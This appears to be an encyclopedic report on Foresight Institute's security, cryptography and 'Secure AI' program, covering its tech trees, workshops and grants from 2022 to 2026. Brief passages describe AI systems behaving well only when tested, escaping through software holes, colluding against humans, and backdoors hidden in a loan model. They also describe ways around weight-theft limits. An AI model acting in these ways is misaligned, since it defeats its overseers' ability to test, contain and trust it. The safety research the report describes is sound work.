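A tech tree is a map of the capabilities an ambitious goal requires and the problems in the way. The name comes from strategy games, in which players unlock one technology after another. Foresight Institute made early trees for nanotechnology, neurotechnology, space, longevity and cryptography to show newcomers and funders where they could help. Participants at one of its Vision Weekend conferences added many entries on intelligent cooperation before the 2022 launch. The bounties were meant to fill in the trees. Foresight Institute explained to its mailing list that experts submitted challenges from their part of a tree, and that it paid researchers for answers and project proposals.

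Foresight launched a tech tree for AI in 2025. Linda Petrini, an AI researcher and writer, was its lead curator and presented it to the seminar group at an event described in Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Tech Tree Launch*. Its five goals are a cooperative AI ecosystem, private collaboration on AI, secure and robust systems, transparent and verifiable systems, and aligned agents. Foresight Institute's newsletter item *New Tech Tree for Secure AI, Nobel Laureate David Baker Interview* presents the tree as a guide to "secure and beneficial AI". *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*, Foresight's post on the forum LessWrong, also makes a multipolar future part of the aim. A funder who doubts that many competing systems would be safer than one can still use the tree, but should know that its makers favour a multipolar future.

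### The program's place at Foresight

The program has remained one of Foresight's main tracks, while the others have changed. King's report lists four working groups in 2021, and Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend France* names the five programs that Duettmann directed in 2023. Foresight Institute's *Seminar Groups* lists the six current focus areas.

| Working groups, 2021 | Duettmann's programs, 2023 | Focus areas now |
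|---|---|---|
| Computer Science | Intelligent Cooperation | Secure AI |
| Molecular Machines | Molecular Machines | Nanotechnology |
| Biotech & Health Extension | Biotech & Health Extension | Longevity Biotechnology |
| – | Neurotech | Neurotechnology |
| – | Space | Space |
| Existential Hope | – | Existential Hope |

Neurotechnology probably grew out of the biotechnology group, whose aims in 2021 included improving cognition. Existential Hope, which promotes positive visions of the future, is the only current focus area without a seminar group. It isn't listed among the 2023 programs, although Foresight Institute's biography of Duettmann from that year credits her with founding the Existential Hope website.

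### The current seminar group

The Secure AI group continues the Intelligent Cooperation seminars. It meets online once a month and sells annual subscriptions, according to Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Seminar Group*. Subscribers can join the live discussions and attend off-the-record sessions, while Foresight publishes recordings of the others. Some talks are open to people without a subscription. Foresight Institute's event page *Mapping the jagged edges of AI with the tools of cognitive science* offers pay-what-you-want tickets with a suggested donation of $10, although the host must approve each registration. The 2026 page still calls the host the Intelligent Cooperation Group.

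Most of the talks are now about AI. Five of the eight recordings on the group's page have AI in the title, and a sixth recording is about training AI agents to discover drugs. Anders Sandberg, who spoke in 2021 about cooperating with extraterrestrials, returned to discuss AI and human autonomy.

In his talk, Foresight Institute's *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, Andrew Trask praises the new tech tree as one of the most complete classifications of the parts of secure AI. He criticises it for not showing what a combined system would look like, even though nearly every solution in it depends on combining several branches. This is a serious gap because the parts can interfere with one another. For example, encryption that keeps data private can also make it harder to check what an AI system did with the data.

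Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, spoke about why AI systems can outperform people at some tasks and fail at others that look easy. He argued that cognitive science offers two ways to predict the failures. Researchers can study general properties of neural networks that might limit current systems, or they can test AI systems on problems that are hard for human minds. He reported that the second approach had predicted failures in language models and models that interpret images.

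## How did the focus move toward AGI safety from 2022?

The focus changed most between October 2022 and July 2023. At Foresight's October workshop, most talks were about cryptography and related technologies, and only about a quarter were mainly about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. At the next workshop, in July 2023, nearly every talk was about AI, and the speakers included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Foresight was then about to open its first AI safety grants, which it said it was offering because AGI might arrive sooner than expected.

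### The 2022 workshop

Miller chaired the Crypto, Security, AI Workshop in San Francisco on 4–5 October 2022. His company, Agoric, sponsored it together with Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised data storage. In the invitation, *Join our Foresight Crypto, Security & AI Workshop*, Foresight Institute asked specialists to look for opportunities that people in a single field might miss. The invitation's themes were loosely based on *Gaming the Future*, and it mentioned neither AGI nor AI safety. Foresight's current web page, *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop*, gives a different impression because it reuses the text of the 2024 invitation.

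*Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022) lists 64 participants. Many worked on blockchain projects such as Filecoin and Worldcoin, and three worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Foresight Institute's agenda opened with Duettmann speaking on the long-term potential of cryptocommerce. Only one of its 22 talks had AGI in the title, a talk on information security by Jeffrey Ladish, then at Anthropic.

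Working groups proposed seven projects, several of which had little to do with AI safety. One was a way for couples or housemates to settle decisions by saying what each outcome was worth to them in dollars. Another was a legal trust to share the profits of AI companies with humanity if those profits reached about 1% of world output.

The group around Miller proposed a prize for usable security, named after the computer security pioneer Norm Hardy. They argued that consent means little if people can't tell from a screen what they are consenting to. Foresight Institute now awards the $10,000 Norm Hardy Prize.

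Another group wanted to apply zero-knowledge proofs to machine learning. The owner of a model would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, run a test, and attach a proof that the fingerprinted model produced the score. A customer or regulator could check the proof without seeing the model. This would stop an owner from testing one model and selling another, but it would not show that the test measured anything important.

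### Duettmann's case to AI safety researchers

In early 2023, Foresight Institute's *EA relevant Foresight Institute workshops in 2023 WBE and AI* invited a new audience of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Foresight thought effective altruists' ideas about risk had not yet reached most scientists and engineers. In April, Duettmann's *How security and cryptography can aid AI safety* (2023) described what AI safety researchers could learn from security specialists. She wrote that she was no expert in these fields and was passing on examples from Foresight's security community.

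The first of the five parts, *AI infosec*, covers information security at AI developers. Even a well-behaved AI system is dangerous if someone can steal it. Duettmann expects states to try, and thinks cyberattacks could in some ways be more destabilising than nuclear threats. Small states can launch them. Victims need time to trace them, and attackers can plant evidence against someone else, so a government might retaliate against the wrong country.

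Secure software also depends on trustworthy hardware, since a chip may contain a hidden trap door. One remedy is to load an open processor design onto reprogrammable chips, with a different random layout on each, so that a saboteur can't know in advance which part of the chip to corrupt. Duettmann concedes that a manufacturer who did this couldn't compete on price. She also points out that stories in which an AI system talks a human into releasing it assume better security than anyone has, since the system might just find a hole in the software.

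In *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, Duettmann compares how the two fields think. Security engineers assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws, and an AI system pursuing the wrong goal might find flaws in much the same way. She describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for a "red team" that tries to invent situations in which a system would fail disastrously. Developers train the system on those failures and repeat the process until the team finds no more. This is useful, but a system that can recognise a test may behave well only when it is being tested.

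She also borrows a warning about interfaces from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Someone might ask a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, get a reassuring reply, and treat it as evidence that the plan is safe. Security designers have long dealt with a similar problem in warning boxes where users must make a decision without enough information.

The third part, *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, looks for a rule that very different minds could share. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a firewall. Respecting a boundary means affecting what is inside only through channels the other side has opened. Object-capability programming already works like this, much as a customer gives a courier one package instead of the key to the house.

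Duettmann leaves open how to describe more complicated boundaries, such as spoken consent, in Critch's formal terms. A reader suggested that an agent crosses a boundary when it makes another agent's future harder to predict. This definition is too broad, since a competitor's new product also makes a shopkeeper's future harder to predict.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

The fourth part, *Cryptographic and auxiliary approaches relevant for AI*, surveys specific tools. Its boldest example is Trask's encrypted neural network, which relies on homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted numbers and get the right answer in encrypted form.

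A toy version uses only remainders. Suppose the owner's secret key is 101, and the owner encrypts a small number by adding a random multiple of 101. Then 3 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 5 might become 5 + 4 × 101 = 409. A stranger who has only the encrypted numbers can double the first and add the second to get 1,829. The owner divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 11, the correct value of 2 × 3 + 5. Multiplication works too, since 710 × 409 = 290,390, which leaves a remainder of 15, the correct value of 3 × 5.

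Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, so someone else could in principle train or run one without learning the numbers that make it work. The toy code is easy to break, because anyone who learns that 710 stands for 3 knows that 707 is a multiple of the key. Practical schemes also add a little random noise to each encrypted number. The noise grows with every operation and would eventually make the answer unreadable, so a long calculation must repeatedly reduce it, which is one reason the method is slow.

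Encryption protects well against theft as long as the key is safe. Having a human hold the key is a weaker safeguard against the AI system itself, because someone has to decrypt an answer to use it, and encryption doesn't make the answer honest. If an AI agent took thousands of actions a day, the person with the key would probably approve them in bulk.

Duettmann is more doubtful about combining AI with blockchains. Blockchains are too slow to run anything but a trivial AI system, and a harmful system on a ledger that nobody can alter might be impossible to stop. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, suggested using smart contracts only to record what data providers are owed, and keeping the training centralised. This would be safer, but whoever trained the AI system would still control it.

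The last part, *Upskilling, bridge-building, research on security/cryptography*, recommends security careers, joint workshops and more research. It also includes the strongest objection to the sequence. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that security methods would scale to advanced AI, because security that is general enough has to take account of what people want, which would make it as hard to achieve as a friendly AI system. His objection is weaker for simple limits, since software can stop a program from opening a file without understanding anyone's goals, and stronger when an AI system has permission to act and uses it badly.

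### The 2023 workshop

Foresight invited sixty people to a workshop at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on 10–11 July 2023. The LessWrong notice, *Security, Cryptograhy AI Workshop in SF*, gave the goal as cooperation "toward securing AI". On the event page, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation*, Foresight also asked whether cryptography and security offered "differential technology development paths" for AGI, meaning ways to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

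Jan Leike of OpenAI presented the company's plan to build an automated alignment researcher. He said OpenAI was devoting 20% of its computing power to aligning superintelligence and would deliberately train misaligned models to test its methods (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*). Kipply Chen of Anthropic said alignment was at an early stage but expected it to advance faster than AI capabilities.

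Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford showed that the techniques could also help attackers. He described how someone training a model to judge loan applications could hide a back door in choices that look random. Anyone who knew the secret could then change an application slightly to get the decision they wanted without being detected.

Participants voted for the most promising projects. One of the three winners would use AI to turn articles, podcasts and videos into maps of the arguments in them. Another was a personal AI assistant that would protect its user's private data.

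The third aimed to prevent AI systems from colluding against humans. The group proposed to catalogue methods of collusion, run simulations to find which conditions encourage it, and then look for ways to block it. It suspected that private channels and long-lasting identities help colluders, and suggested giving agents varied goals and replacing them often. The group acknowledged that such measures could also prevent useful cooperation and produce tools for surveillance. The measures also conflict with Miller's case for voluntary cooperation. He relies partly on reputation to make deals safe, and an agent that is about to be replaced has little reason to protect its reputation.

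### The 2024 workshop

The next workshop, on 14–15 May 2024, was titled "AGI: Cryptography, Security & Multipolar Scenarios". Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) reports that about sixty experts attended, and it summarises 18 talks, all related to AI. The workshop's questions were which goals would make a multipolar AGI scenario safe and beneficial, which tools could help, and what was holding those tools back.

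In one of the more practical talks, Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, explained how to make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and a thief can't use just a small part of them, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its computers. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. This gives defenders time to notice, although an insider with physical access to the machines could get around the limit.

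Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said her organisation didn't expect anyone to solve technical alignment before AGI, so it was working for regulation to buy time. She thought a world with many developers might have more varied defences and faster innovation, but that rules would be harder to agree on and an arms race could develop. Richard Ngo of OpenAI spoke on what multi-agent alignment should aim for, a topic close to the workshop's main question. The report mistakenly prints the summary of a talk on deepfakes under his title.

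The seven projects included war games with language models as players, "observatories" to watch for early signs of AI-related crises, and a platform for evaluating private models on private data. Another group wanted to forecast how AI would change cybersecurity and build AI tools that find and repair flaws in open-source software.

At a workshop on making a world of many powers safe, a group on international coordination proposed that the riskiest AI models should run only on a shared international computing facility, similar to the physics laboratory CERN. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would set the standards. Putting the most dangerous systems under a central authority is defensible, since a single careless developer could harm everyone, but it is very different from voluntary cooperation.

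### Grants for AI safety

Foresight told the 2023 participants about its AI safety grants before the official launch and encouraged them to apply. According to Duettmann's *Announcing Foresight Institute's AI Safety Grants Program*, it expected to give $1–1.2 million a year in three areas:

- neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation, which is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a brain does;
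- computer security and cryptography for AI systems;
- multipolar scenarios in which AI systems cooperate without colluding or deceiving people.

The first area rests on the hope that emulated minds could arrive before unaligned AGI and would be "human-aligned" because they copy human brains. Foresight was also interested in cheaper methods, such as training a model on video of a laboratory mouse's whole life, without any data from its brain. Copying a brain would probably preserve more human values than training an AI system from scratch. But humans often mistreat one another, and an emulated human who could think faster and copy themselves would have temptations that no human has faced. The video method is riskier still because it copies only behaviour, and two minds can behave alike for different reasons.

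In an undated request on the funding site Manifund, Foresight Institute said it had given $440,000 to ten projects since August 2023. It thought that those ten could have used $2.4 million and that another 12 applications deserved support. It asked for up to $3 million more, 20% of it for running the program.

The 2024 workshop report describes 11 grantees in security and multipolar AI but omits the grant amounts. Adam Gleave's group at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, planned to measure how much computing power an attacker needs to defeat a model of a given size after a given amount of defensive training. A regular pattern could show whether defences will keep up as models grow. Esben Kran's Apart Research planned to test how well language models can hack in realistic exercises. Two of the six grants in multipolar AI went to the training programs MATS and PIBBSS to support additional researchers.

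Most entries describe plans, but the clearest result came from a workshop on boundaries that Christopher Lakin ran in Austin in February 2024. Thirteen researchers came up with new research directions and a possible formal definition of "boundary protocols", the subject Duettmann had left open a year before. They also planned a follow-up meeting for April.

In late 2024, Foresight added a fourth area to its AI safety grants, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting (*New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*). By 2025 the planned budget had more than doubled again, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a listing for effective altruists. The same listing gives a range of $10,000 to over $300,000 per grant. Foresight now makes these grants through its AI Nodes program, for which Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, gives a lower total.

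| Call | Areas | Planned total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neurotechnology, security, multipolar AI | $1–1.2 million |
| Late 2024 | The same three, plus automated research and forecasting | $1.5–2 million |
| 2025 | The same four | $4.5–5.5 million |
| AI Nodes | AI safety and AI for science | About $3 million |

The totals are planned amounts, and Foresight may have spent more or less. The money for the Nodes must also cover work outside AI safety, including longevity research.

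### The AI Nodes and the Berlin workshop

The AI Nodes are hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, office space and computing power. Longterm Wiki's *Foresight Institute* describes their purpose as countering the centralisation of AI, partly by supporting private and decentralised AI systems. Projects that need privacy can use local computers instead of a large company's cloud. Foresight Institute's event page for the San Francisco launch, *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, shows 267 attendees.

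Foresight had promised another security workshop for 2025, but its list of past events, Foresight Institute's *Workshops*, shows none for that year. The next one listed is the Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop in Berlin on 18–19 July 2026. Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* describes about 80 participants and a $10,000 prize for the best project. The workshop had three themes: AI that finds and repairs security flaws, AI that works on private data, and AI systems that cooperate without central control.

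The Berlin workshop gave AI a larger role in defence. Its organisers wanted AI systems to find vulnerabilities, write formal proofs and attack their own side's defences to test them, whereas in 2022 Miller had warned that AI would make software easier to attack. Pascal Berrang spoke about using zero-knowledge proofs to verify safety properties, which extends the 2022 proposal for proving a model's test scores.

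### Why "Secure AI"?

Foresight changed the heading from "Intelligent Cooperation" to "Secure AI" at some point between the 2024 workshop and the end of 2025. The recordings on its *2024 AGI* page are still titled "Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2024". The AI tech tree used "Secure AI" in 2025, and an older copy of Foresight's Secure AI page seems to date from late that year. Foresight has since listed the 2022, 2023 and 2024 workshops under the new heading.

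Neither version of the Secure AI page explains the name change. One plausible reason is that the new name is easier for AI safety researchers and funders to understand. Duettmann had already used similar words in her 2023 CoinDesk opinion piece, "How Crypto Can Help Secure AI". The program's aim has changed less than its name, since the current page still mentions improving cooperation "across humans and ultimately AIs".

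### A change of emphasis or a new direction?

Arguably, only the emphasis changed. Foresight had brought people together to discuss AGI every year from 2017 to 2019, and according to its Manifund request, its AI workshops turned more toward security and cryptography from 2020. On that account, the program began with AGI, spent a few years on security and cryptography tools, and then applied them to AGI. The argument for a multipolar future also stayed much the same.

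The change in time horizon is harder to fit into this account. In 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann hoped that secure systems would gradually develop alongside insecure ones and replace them. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) instead favours projects that can show concrete results within one to three years and reduce existential risk from AI before AGI arrives. Such a grant can fund a test of a model's hacking skills but is poorly suited to replacing the foundations of the world's software. If AGI is close, the new criteria make sense and the older plan was probably too slow.

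Public reaction doesn't help much in judging the results. LessWrong readers gave 24 points to the introduction to Duettmann's sequence, 14 to its last part, and 56 to Lakin's later collection of work on boundaries. Commenters on the grants announcement thanked Foresight or expressed interest in applying. At the workshops, people often voted on projects they had worked on.

According to Foresight's Manifund request, the grants could fail because the projects turn out worse than expected or because the chosen areas don't matter for AI safety. Milestones and regular check-ins can reveal an underperforming project but not a poor choice of area, because a project may meet every milestone and still achieve little for AI safety.
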